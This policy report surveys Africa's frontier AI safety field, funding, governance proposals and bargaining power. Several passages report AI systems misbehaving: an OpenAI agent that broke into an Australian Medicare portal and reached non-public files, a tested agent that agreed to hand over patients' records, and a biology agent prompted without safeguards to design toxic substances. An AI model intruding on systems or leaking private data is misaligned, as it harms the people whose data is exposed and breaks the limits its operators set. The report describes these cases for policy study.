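Probably fewer than fifty people in Africa work mainly on the risks of frontier AI, and hardly any of them work for governments. Most belong to small non-profit groups in Kenya and South Africa that depend on foreign grants. Many more African researchers study AI ethics, and they increasingly call that work AI safety too.

A rough way to distinguish frontier AI safety work from work on existing AI harms is to ask whether a project would still matter if AI had stopped improving in 2023. A tool that detects faked election videos would still matter, but research on controlling highly capable agents mostly would not. Several organisations do some of both.

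### Groups that study frontier risks

The ILINA Program, based in Kenya, is the African group most clearly devoted to catastrophic risk. It has run seminars and fellowships for young Africans since about 2022. Research topics in its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* include preventing large-scale biological attacks with advanced AI and using existing law against catastrophic or existential risks. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, and one of its scholars, Gathoni Ireri, led the writing of the framework for Africa-centred safety tests described earlier. The field is small, and the same people appear in it repeatedly. Abungu is also a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, and Ireri also works for the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*.

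AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, trains researchers and studies how well tests of AI models work. Leo Hyams founded it and runs it with a few colleagues. In *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the charitable funding website Manifund, he reports that he also led a team of four that completed four paid research tasks for Britain's AI Security Institute.

The group's main achievement of 2026 was that fellowship, a three-month programme that ended in April. Fellows could study cooperative AI, which is about how AI agents and people can work together when their interests differ, or "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their work and decisions. One fellow, Omer Abead, built a test of whether an agent can identify when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents. The joint tests with Kenya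 found a similar problem, when an agent agreed to hand over patients' records.

More than 1,000 people applied for the fellowship and ten got in. They came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are African, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. At least six of the ten therefore came from outside Africa. So far, the programme has done more to establish Cape Town as a place for safety research than to increase the number of African safety researchers.

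In Ghana, Darlington Akogo of the company minoHealth AI prompted Moremi Bio, an AI agent for biology, to design toxic substances with no safeguards in place. According to Research ICT Africa, he concluded that such models have significant potential for misuse. Designing a substance is not the same as making one, but this is African research on one of the gravest risks, which the African Union left out of its strategy.

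Newer groups mostly teach. Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa* describes a volunteer organisation that enrolled 40 learners from six countries. Of these, 22 finished, but the organisation then lacked the money to develop their best projects further. AI Safety Hub Nigeria is building a network of university groups, and Manifund's *AI Safety Nigeria* describes a separate non-profit that runs reading groups, boot camps and summits. AI Safety Zambia started in 2026 and still lists its research and testing roles as "coming soon".

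### Universities and institutes with a broader agenda

The University of Cape Town opened its African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the Global Center on AI Governance on 28 September 2025, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. The UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists plans for an honours course in technical AI safety, red-teaming workshops, and places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. The hub teaches some frontier safety, but its own research is mainly about ethics and present harms. The UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus* lists studies of AI-related violence against women, tools to detect disinformation in African languages, and methods for red-teaming "African-trained AI systems", which are not frontier models.

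Rachel Adams's Global Center on AI Governance is best known for an index that compares how 138 countries handle responsible AI. Research ICT Africa concentrates on justice and policy. Scott Timcke, one of its researchers, summarizes its view as "AI safety without justice is just safety for some." In 2026 it appointed four scholars from Southern African universities for three months to work on what it calls "Just AI" (*RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows*).

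The newest centre has "safety" in its name but deals mainly with standards. Eswatini's standards authority and the company AICE Africa launched it in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), the centre will start by modernising the authority's operations, partly with a new AI platform. A laboratory to test AI systems under African conditions is still only a proposal.

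### The African Agenda

Much of this community helped write *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun et al., August 2025), which has 25 authors. Seven are at the Global Center on AI Governance, and others are at Research ICT Africa, the University of Cape Town, and universities in Ghana and Europe.

They define AI safety as the field covering the security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks of frontier models. In practice, they include any significant threat from AI to people or the environment. This broad scope lets researchers who study electronic waste and researchers who study deceptive agents sign the same paper, but it also makes it hard to tell how much attention frontier risks get.

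Segun and colleagues' risk map uses the same three causes as the *International AI Safety Report*. Malicious use covers surveillance, manipulation of public opinion, foreign influence, military AI, cybercrime and abuse of women and girls. Ugandan police, for instance, said facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists there fear the government will use the cameras against its critics. Malfunctions cover unreliable and biased systems, and systemic risks cover job losses and environmental damage.

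Few of these examples involve frontier AI. The clearest is a group that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence Ghana's presidential election, until OpenAI closed its accounts. The map has no entry for biological weapons. One heading includes "loss of control", but the text under it is about armed groups hijacking military technology, not AI systems escaping human control. By the rough test above, most of the map covers AI ethics.

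The most quoted figure from Segun and colleagues is that only 11 of 41 African states (26.8%) showed any activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. This figure also needs care, because the data stop in November 2023 and little was required to count as activity. Part of the evidence for Kenya, which did best, is a statement in a digital plan that a future AI strategy should ensure safety. Surely far fewer African governments were doing anything about frontier models.

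The five proposals are more specific, although Segun and colleagues attach no budget to them.

| Proposal | What it would involve | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights approach | Strong laws against AI harms, and a say for the communities affected | No binding continental rules on AI |
| African AI Safety Institute | Testing of local models, research on risks, and enough compute to evaluate frontier models | No such institute; the Cape Town hub does part of the job |
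| Public AI literacy | Free online courses, lessons in schools, campaigns | Scattered courses |
| Early-warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages | Real-time detection of deepfakes and disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio | Safety tests in seven to ten languages at a time |
| Annual African Union forum | All 55 member states, a mandate of at least ten years and a yearly report on risks | No public sign of a meeting |

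The literacy proposal addresses a real lack of knowledge about AI. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* reports a survey in which 75% of South African respondents knew very little about it.

The early-warning system is the most troubling of the five. It would cover only false or manipulative content, so it would give no warning of a cyberattack or an engineered disease. A government could also use a system that scans messages for incendiary narratives to find its opponents, and Segun and colleagues themselves note that many African leaders do not tolerate opposition. The human rights laws would have to be in place and enforceable before the system was safe to build.

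### A quicker route through the Africa AI Council

Joanna Wiaterek, Cecil Abungu and Chinasa Okolo had made a narrower proposal at Brookings in May 2025. Wiaterek and Abungu also signed the African Agenda, so the two plans are more like versions of one group's proposal than independent support for the same idea.

Their plan relies on the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries, had launched in Kigali a month earlier. The Council would first form a temporary working group of African experts to agree on a regional position and speak for Africa abroad, for example in the international network of AI safety institutes. (Brookings describes Africa as excluded from the network's discussions, though Kenya had joined as a founding member six months earlier.) The Council would then set up a permanent task force to check that AI models used in Africa meet its safety standards.

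Brookings is more direct about severe harm than the African Agenda, saying that advanced AI could cause large-scale devastation or even human extinction. Its plan is also faster and cheaper, since a working group needs no building or compute. The plan's weakness is that the Council, which would host the group, exists to build an AI industry. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo expect the Council to avoid regulation-heavy positions, and a task force inside it might have to tell its parent body that a popular product was unsafe. An independent institute would avoid that conflict but would take years to fund.

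In September 2025 Research ICT Africa still described the task force as something people had called for. In 2026 Liz Orembo was arguing for a regional safety institute, which suggests that neither plan had got far.

### South Africa's institute that never opened

South Africa's government has come closer than any other in Africa to planning its own safety institute. Its draft national AI policy of April 2026 proposed a National AI Safety Institute, along with a regulator, an ethics board, an ombudsperson and an insurance fund, according to the law firm Bowmans.

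The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew South Africa's draft AI policy on 26 April, 16 days after its release, after News24 journalists found that several of its academic sources did not exist. He said the failure had compromised the policy's integrity and credibility (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) describes the references as AI hallucinations. Malatsi later promised a new draft by March 2027 (Schutters, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, 2026), and Whitehead's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026) reports that the public will not see it before then.

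The institute may return in the new draft, but the episode caused a delay of about a year. It also suggests that the department had too few people who could check a document about AI, let alone staff an institute to test AI.

### People and money

Nobody seems to have published a census of the field. About ten people named on public staff lists in Africa work mainly on frontier risks, six of them at AI Safety South Africa, where some are probably part-time. Including ILINA's fellows and people missing from those lists would raise the total, so the estimate is fewer than fifty. Students would add more, but many of them will go on to other careers. The three African nominees to the *International AI Safety Report* hardly change the figure because they have other jobs.

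AI Safety South Africa has disclosed the most about its funding. It received $117,000 from the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute. For the fellowship, it also received $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation. These sums total $381,000 over more than a year, not counting an undisclosed amount from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Gates Foundation gave almost six times as much to the African Next Voices language project alone.

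ILINA has less to spend. In its Manifund appeal, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, it asked for money to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere. The appeal was short of its goal by $79,950, enough to cover six stipends.

### Why it is hard to stay

ILINA wants to match foreign stipends because its best people can leave. Some groups even count such departures as successes. AI Safety Hub Nigeria aims to prepare Africans for global safety careers, and ILINA advertises its record of getting them into leading organisations. A Kenyan who works at Oxford can still help Kenya, and may have contacts she couldn't get in Nairobi. But she is not available when a ministry needs a safety report read next week. Segun and colleagues observe that much of the African work on AI safety comes from experts abroad and from people outside government.

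Visa requirements make it difficult for Africans to attend short programmes and conferences in rich countries. AI Safety South Africa promotes Cape Town as a place that can take researchers whom Britain or the United States would turn away. Hosting them there is also cheaper, at about $20,500 per fellow for three months, including travel and housing.

Only 2% of that, about $410, is for compute. At the African price given earlier, it would rent one H100 chip for 30 hours. The company Lambda helped by donating chip time to the fellowship, but a research programme can't rely on donations. Segun and colleagues say that a lack of compute makes it difficult for African groups to run complex automated tests of frontier models, which is a core part of what safety institutes do. More money would not guarantee access to unreleased models, because developers decide who may examine them. African researchers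 can get into this kind of testing through paid work for the British institute, but on the institute's terms.

### Whose priorities are these?

A sceptical African official could conclude from this list of funders that frontier safety is a foreign priority pursued by African staff, and some evidence supports that view. ILINA receives its grants through BERI, an American charity founded to reduce existential risk. One of ILINA's fellowship topics is how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risks from AI. This presupposes that they should be more concerned, which is in dispute. The Cape Town fellowship also asked for research that fitted the Cooperative AI Foundation's objectives, although it allowed other subjects if a donor would fund them.

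The usual reply is that "AI for development" depends on foreign money too. In June 2026, companies and start-ups signed seven partnerships in Bologna under a G7-endorsed development hub (Whitehead, 2026, *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna Under G7-Endorsed AI Hub*). Foreign money also funds work on ethics. The Cape Town hub has Canadian and British government funders, and one of the 25 people who wrote the African Agenda works for the Canadian funder. A four-year project to bring African values into global AI rules also seems to have support from Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, judging by *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project to Centre African Values* (Whitehead, 2026).

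This reply works against anyone who dismisses safety research because of its funders but accepts development projects with similar backers. It doesn't show that either is independent of its funders. The two also differ, because donors strengthened a preference for development that African governments already had, while nobody has shown a comparable public demand for research on loss of control. Foreign money may therefore largely have made that research a priority.

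Foreign-funded research can still be right, and its content is a better guide than its funding. Ireri, Abungu and their co-authors used Rwandan and Kenyan GDP to criticise American companies' harm thresholds, which would be unexpected from people who simply repeated the views of Western safety researchers. ILINA's topic on persuading governments is harder to defend, and a better research question would be whether governments ought to be persuaded. An African government that wanted to choose the questions itself could fund ten fellowships like those in Cape Town for about $205,000 a year.

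## Does putting development first leave Africa following rules made by others?

African governments mostly follow frontier AI rules and standards that they had little part in making. Critics say the governments are partly responsible for this because they treat AI as a means of development and leave its dangers to others. Several countries that took frontier risk seriously from the start also follow rules made largely by others, which weakens that explanation.

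### Rules that arrive with the product

A bank in Lagos that builds its customer service on an American model accepts the developer's policy on what the model will do, which the developer can change. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced stronger safeguards to stop both companies' models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. The policy is sensible, but a security researcher in Nairobi may now find that a model refuses questions it used to answer, and there is no sign that any Kenyan official had a say in the decision.

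Technical standards spread in a similar way. In August 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, finalised its first encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. In June 2026 the White House moved the deadline for federal agencies to switch from 2035 to 2031. Neither decision binds South African companies, but in October Courtenay and Puka (2026) cited both in *Post-quantum cryptography is not a future problem* as reasons for South African organisations to start planning. They work for companies that sell security certificates, so they have a commercial interest in presenting the switch as urgent. They are probably right, though, because South African firms depend on browsers, phones and cloud services that will follow the American standards.

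Just Security's *Africa’s AI Strategies Cannot Say No* reports that the Nigerian government describes its national AI strategy as "guided" by a Google report. Google's report recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", which would bring business to its cloud division. Google, Meta and Microsoft helped organise the strategy workshop, and Google committed $2.1 million to a fund for implementing the strategy. This is good evidence for the critics' explanation, since Google could present its advice as help with development.

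### Who may have chips and model weights

In January 2025, the US issued a licensing rule for the weights of the most advanced AI models. The rule exempted 18 allies, none of them African. Brookings expected African governments to have trouble qualifying, partly because the rule favoured partners that did not depend on China, the leading exporter of AI technology to Africa.

The US government never enforced the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, announced in May 2025 that it would replace the rule. On 19 November 2026, BIS formally withdrew most of it, including the controls on weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

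The new rule again requires licences for advanced chips going to certain groups of countries. These groups included Egypt, Libya and Sudan when the United States first imposed such requirements on them in 2023. If Egypt is still on the list, Cassava will need licensed chips for its planned data centre there, but probably not for its sites in Kenya and Nigeria. The rule also adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because American officials fear that chips sold there will end up in China.

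Another part of the rule affects whom an African company may serve. BIS (2026) says this part is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. A data centre anywhere in the world now comes under American licensing if it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Each of Cassava's chips in Cape Town counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips, or 38% of the site. If Cassava rented more than that to Chinese customers, its suppliers would need an American licence to send it more chips. Networked sites can count as one, so building in five countries might not raise the limit.

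BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and Cassava could submit one. But the rule took effect on the day it was published, so any comment comes when it is already in force.

Washington's influence over unreleased models is much harder to see. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking and communications security agency, examines these models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Africans may well be safer as a result, but they cannot comment on the criteria because these are unpublished.

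### Tests built around other users

Iluobe and Selvan use the term "governance dependency" for reliance on rules designed elsewhere, which may fit African conditions badly. Even a well-meaning developer tests first for the dangers that its own government and largest customers worry about, in the language its staff speak. GPT-5.2, for instance, looked safer when tested with the translated prompts described earlier than with prompts adapted to African settings.

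Some African writers want the continent to check foreign AI for itself. *Who will decide whether AI is safe for Africa?* (2026), an opinion piece in the Ghanaian newspaper B&FT, calls in its standfirst for governments and businesses to build the skills and institutions to evaluate the AI their economies increasingly depend on. These would help African countries test models, but wouldn't give them access to unreleased ones.

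### Who hears of a danger first

In their statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. According to VandeHei, the companies and the administration had been talking privately since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute, and the administration asked them to pause the work.

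Three US agencies warned the public on 2 December of discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. A British official confirmed the discovery a day later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

On 3 December, African media reported that large technology companies had publicly called for faster encryption upgrades. The coverage included Ngugi (2026), *Big Tech Companies Back Faster Shift to Quantum-Resistant Security*, in Kenya and TechCentral's *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) in South Africa. No public report shows whether the US government or the companies briefed the governments of Kenya, South Africa or any other African country before the public heard. Such a briefing could also have been secret, as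 Britain's was until an official mentioned it to journalists.

Telling fewer governments lowers the risk that the details leak, and American officials feared that China would steal the work. But a warning can leave out how an attack would work, as the public notice of 2 December did when it told everyone to upgrade faster. A central bank in Accra could have used the same advice in August.

The delay probably did little harm this time, since the British and American agencies saw no immediate threat and replacing encryption takes years. It could matter more for secrets, because a spy who recorded a ministry's encrypted messages during those months might be able to read them later, and new encryption cannot protect messages already copied. The NSA's two jobs also conflict here, because it protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. Nobody has shown that it used these weaknesses,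 but African governments have no reason to assume that it would put their security first. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, asked the companies to act in the interest of "the American people and the world", then called the safety, security and prosperity of the American people the administration's "North Star".

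The second case differed from the first because OpenAI, which caused the problem, was slow to tell the victim. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The table follows the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's account.

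| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cyber agency |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

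OpenAI took about eight weeks of the 84 days before the email to notice the break-in, then waited nearly four more because it wanted to finish investigating. Earlier in September the acting prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who by his account did not mention the break-in. The Australian government then took twelve days to ask for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays inside the government as well.

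Australia is a rich American ally and a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. If it had to wait 84 days, Malawi has little reason to expect better treatment. Australia also had a cyber agency to investigate, ministers willing to publish the email, and newspapers that kept asking questions. OpenAI apologised. In a country with no computer security response team, the email might have gone unread.

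### Can a development strategy say no?

According to Just Security, Africa follows rules made by others because of the idea of development itself. African governments use the word to justify both independence from foreign companies and partnership with them, so it gives officials no basis for choosing between the two. Zimbabwe's strategy, for example, promises both "computational sovereignty" and alliances with foreign technology firms, but has no separate budget. A data-labelling contract that pays $2 an hour creates jobs, so it counts as development even if the work makes people ill. Just Security recommends that governments replace the word with specific duties, such as equal minimum pay for outsourced workers, independent safety audits and rules on where companies store African data.

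Just Security's proposals are better than its diagnosis. One of its examples is South Africa's copyright reform, which would have given blind readers more access to books. The United States threatened to withdraw trade benefits worth $2.38 billion over the reform. South Africa knew what it wanted, and a clearer concept would not have removed the threat. Just Security also confuses two groups of workers in Nairobi. The people a doctor diagnosed with post-traumatic stress were Facebook moderators, not the workers who labelled text for OpenAI.

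Governments that put development first can still block technology projects. Kenya's leaders were as keen on technology investment as any on the continent, but the country used data protection law to act against Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Altman that gave people cryptocurrency in return for scans of their eyes. Kenya suspended the project in August 2023, and a Kenyan court ordered the deletion of the scans in 2025.

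Kenya has no comparable law for frontier AI. Just Security's examples concern labour, data and corporate influence, but the argument also applies to dangerous models. Suppose a company offers a health ministry a free AI agent but declines to share its safety tests. If the strategy only requires officials to consider whether the agent would help more patients, they have no reason to turn it down. The purchasing terms described earlier would give them a reason to refuse.

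### Does delay lock countries in?

Iluobe and Selvan argue, without testing the claim, that the rules made in the next few years will shape AI for decades, so countries that join in early will have more influence than those that wait.

Technical standards fit the argument well. The encryption now being phased out has protected websites for about 25 years, and organisations need years to replace it, so whoever helped to choose its successor will influence security for a long time. NIST chose the new methods through an open competition that drew 82 proposals from 25 countries. Outsiders could take part, but they needed expert cryptographers, not just a minister interested in AI risk.

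Political rules on frontier AI have changed much faster. The United States chose not to enforce its rule on chips and model weights four months after publishing it, and formally withdrew it after 22 months. AI companies have rewritten their definitions of severe harm within a few years. An African government that had no say in the first version of a rule can still try to influence the next, although by then its banks and ministries may depend on a particular supplier.

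### Would more attention to frontier risk have bought influence?

Kenya is the best African case for judging whether joining international AI safety work gives a country influence over it. Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration and helped found the international network of AI safety institutes. Membership let it take part in the network's joint tests, which might well have left out Swahili otherwise.

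Like Kenya, Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it was not a founding member of the network. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI. Meta could resume only after it agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object. Brazil changed a large AI company's behaviour through an ordinary privacy law, much as Kenya did with Worldcoin. Brazil's economy is about sixteen times the size of Kenya's, so Meta had more reason to comply, and two countries are too few to settle the question. Still, both countries had their clearest successes through regulators with legal powers, while Kenya's work on frontier safety gave it a part in designing tests.

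Neither route gives a country much influence over Washington. Singapore helped found the safety network and does far more safety research than Kenya, yet it is on the new list of countries that need chip licences. Qualifying American-owned companies there are exempt from the new requirement, so a US cloud provider can build in Singapore more easily than a local rival. Britain heard about the cryptographic weaknesses through an intelligence partnership that dates from the 1940s, which Kenya could not have joined by paying more attention to AI safety.

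More attention to frontier risk would therefore have helped African states with the design of tests, and perhaps with incident warnings like those Sierra Leone can now expect under the Paris Call, but it would have done little about chips or secrets. States without frontier laboratories would mostly have followed rules made by others, whether they put development or frontier risk first.

### When other people's rules are a bargain

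Following rules made by others can benefit African countries. When a developer in California trains a model to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent, this also protects people in Kampala at no cost to them. Kenya would have to spend about 0.1% of a year's GDP to match what Britain promised its AI taskforce in 2023, and most of the money would pay for repeating British tests. Relying on safety work that others fund is what economists call free-riding, and it is often sensible for a poor country.

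Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's cyber agency, said of the encryption upgrade, for example, that people who use reputable online services and devices with automatic updates will get the stronger protection without doing anything. That applies equally to students in Dakar and Leeds who have recent phones.

African countries can free-ride on other countries' safety work when a danger is the same everywhere and the fix comes with the product. But a model that learned to refuse a harmful request in English may comply with it in Yoruba. A cheap second-hand phone may no longer receive updates, and the software that a contractor wrote for a tax office ten years ago won't receive them either. People can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. The country that pays for the protection can also change its priorities, as Britain did when it dropped bias from its safety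 institute's work.

Governments can fill some of these gaps cheaply. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance, published with its December warning, told operators of sensitive American networks to find and remove several encryption methods, some widely used on websites. Anyone can read that guidance. A phone in Accra may update itself, but someone in Ghana's government has to find out which of its payment and tax systems still use the old methods.

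## What bargaining power does Africa have over frontier AI?

African states have little power to make a frontier developer do anything expensive, but they can probably win some useful concessions that cost developers little. Their best bargaining tools are government contracts and United Nations votes. Africa's minerals give it much less leverage over AI companies than its share of world mining suggests.

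In BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, the lawyer Vincent Okonkwo complains that African AI policies offer ambitions and ethical principles but few "mechanisms of strategic leverage". He wants governments to gain leverage by building infrastructure and skills, which will take years.

### Four tests

A source of leverage is good when Africa supplies a large share of something the other side needs, the other side can't easily replace it, and the African states that control the supply can act together. Restricting the supply must also hurt the other side more than Africa, since otherwise nobody will believe the threat. The ratings below are rough judgements.

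| Source of leverage | Large share | No easy substitute | Joint action | Costs the other side more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Yes | Partly | Not needed | No |
| Platinum-group metals | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Tantalum | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Copper | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| UN votes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Consumer markets | No | No | No | No |
| Language data | Yes | Partly | No | No |
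| Data workers | No | No | No | No |
| Land and energy | No | No | No | Only after construction |
| Public contracts | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, for small demands |

### Minerals

The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 73% of the world's cobalt and Indonesia 14%, according to USGS's *Cobalt* (2026). Congo can therefore act alone. It banned exports in February 2025, replaced the ban with quotas eight months later, and began a second ban on 30 November 2026. MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026) reports that the price of cobalt hydroxide, Congo's main export, more than quadrupled and then almost halved from its peak in April 2026.

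In the first nine months of 2026, Congo shipped 61,441 tonnes, compared with more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. With 58% less to sell, it needed a price about 2.4 times as high to earn the same amount. The price rose well above that at its peak, but by November it was probably only a little over twice its starting level. Congo was therefore roughly breaking even on the restrictions, though without them the glut might have pushed the price below that starting level.

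The gains faded partly because 78% of cobalt is a by-product of copper mining, as IISD's *Commodity Profile Cobalt* (2026) shows. Congolese mines kept producing it during the first ban, and buyers knew the stockpile would eventually reach the market. Meanwhile, Indonesia raised its output by 29% in 2025, according to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026).

Congo can evidently move the price of cobalt, but this would barely affect AI companies because most cobalt goes into batteries, especially for cars and phones. At least 59% of the cobalt hydroxide Congo exported in the first half of 2026 was bound directly for China, based on figures in Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026). An embargo meant to influence a company in California would mainly hurt Chinese refiners.

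Data centres need much more copper than cobalt, for cables and cooling. Congo and Zambia mine roughly a sixth of the world's copper. *DR Congo Bans Copper and Cobalt Concentrate Exports, Lifting the Copper Price* (Diarra, 2026) reports that copper reached its highest price since January when news of Congo's ban on copper concentrate exports broke in August. But data-centre growth will need only 512,000 tonnes of copper in 2030, about 2% of world demand in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency forecast cited in The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. At about $15,000 a tonne, that copper would cost $7.7 billion. If the price doubled, AI companies could afford the extra $7.7 billion far more easily than African electricity companies could afford to pay more for their own copper.

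Africa's share is larger for two metals that AI hardware uses in tiny amounts. South Africa mines about 70% of the world's platinum, which is used in hard disks. Congo, Rwanda and Nigeria mine well over half of the tantalum, which is used in capacitors, the small parts that steady the current on a circuit board. A server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars probably contains less than $100 worth of tantalum, so a higher tantalum price would barely affect its cost. A complete embargo could hurt manufacturers once stocks ran out, until they redesigned their boards around other capacitors. But Congo and Rwanda are unlikely to cooperate on one, because UN experts say Rwanda supports the rebels who seized some of Congo's largest tantalum mines in 2024.

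Gallium, a metal used in some chips and power electronics, is a better example of mineral leverage over AI. China refines 95% of it, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*.

Congo also has more urgent uses for its minerals, so it won't use them as leverage to get AI incident reports. It wants higher prices, and it banned exports of concentrate to force companies to process ore locally, as Reuters' *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says* (2026) reports. In 2025 it signed a minerals partnership with the United States, partly in the hope of ending the war in its east.

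### Votes

The African Group has 54 of the UN's 193 members, or 28%. Most General Assembly decisions need a simple majority, but budgets and other "important questions" need two-thirds of the states that vote for or against. If every state votes, 65 votes against would block such a decision, so the Group would need 11 more from other states. Turnout is often lower. In the February 2026 vote on the AI panel, 119 states voted for or against. At that turnout, 40 votes against would block a two-thirds decision.

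This blocking power is awkward to use, because African states want most of what the UN is likely to propose on AI. A General Assembly resolution also cannot bind OpenAI or even the American government. Their votes are more useful for starting negotiations that richer countries would prefer to avoid.

### The tax precedent

African states have already done this with tax. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had led international tax rulemaking for about sixty years. In December 2022 Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, persuaded the UN General Assembly to discuss alternatives. A year later the Group asked for a binding UN tax convention.

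| Date and body | Question | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Assembly's economic committee | British amendment to drop the word "convention" | 55–107–16 |
| November 2023, same committee | Start work on a convention | 125–48–9 |
| November 2024, same committee | Terms for the negotiations | 125–9–46 |
| February 2025, negotiating committee | Amendment to decide only by consensus | 42–98–10 |

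The United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions* records the 2023 votes. Britain and Switzerland argued that countries would not carry out rules adopted without consensus. South Africa's delegate replied that the existing rules went back to the League of Nations, when most of today's states were colonies. In December, the General Assembly confirmed the decision by 111 votes to 46 in *Promotion of inclusive and effective international tax cooperation at the United Nations* (2023).

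A year later, support in the committee stayed at 125 votes, but opposition fell from 48 to 9. The nine included the United States, Britain and Japan but no member of the European Union. Many opponents had evidently decided to abstain and take part.

The United States walked out on the first day of the organisational session in February 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025). The African Group wanted simple majorities, while European countries wanted consensus. They settled on a two-thirds majority for the convention's protocols if efforts to reach consensus fail.

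Progress on the substance has been slower. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports that delegates began negotiating line by line in August 2026, but neither the African nor the European draft on taxing cross-border services had won enough support. When the talks moved to Nairobi on 30 November, Zambia, for the African Group, proposed that states promise to "adopt" measures against harmful tax practices instead of just "exploring" them. Mexico and four European countries objected, according to *UN tax convention* (2025), a running account by the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. The deadline for the final text is September 2027, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). African states have changed who makes the rules but have not yet collected any tax under new ones.

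Much of the method would work for AI. The Group had one clear demand, voted together, sent officials who knew the subject, and accepted a compromise on voting. It could campaign the same way for African testers to have a role in Guterres's proposed AI framework. The tax convention may also help directly, because its protocol on digital services could make it easier for Kenya to tax the AI it imports.

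However, Kenya can tax sales in Kenya without American consent, and the tax convention would mainly coordinate a power that governments already have. No African government has the power to inspect a model in California. The convention could still raise money if the United States stayed out, but a safety treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly every frontier developer.

The tax talks are also slow. The campaign will have taken 57 months if the text is ready on time. At the pace given earlier, the length of programming tasks that AI can finish would double at least eight times in that period. Rich countries do have less reason to resist on AI safety than on tax, because a safer model benefits Americans and Zambians alike, while tax talks divide a fixed sum.

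### Customers, speakers and sites

Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 2.5% of the AI market, according to a GSMA estimate. At that share, an AI company earns about a seventh as much per African as per person worldwide. If every African government blocked a model, its developer would lose perhaps 2.5% of its sales, and African users would lose the model. The threat of a block should become stronger, since about a quarter of the world's people will probably be African by 2050. A company might accept small demands now to keep those future customers.

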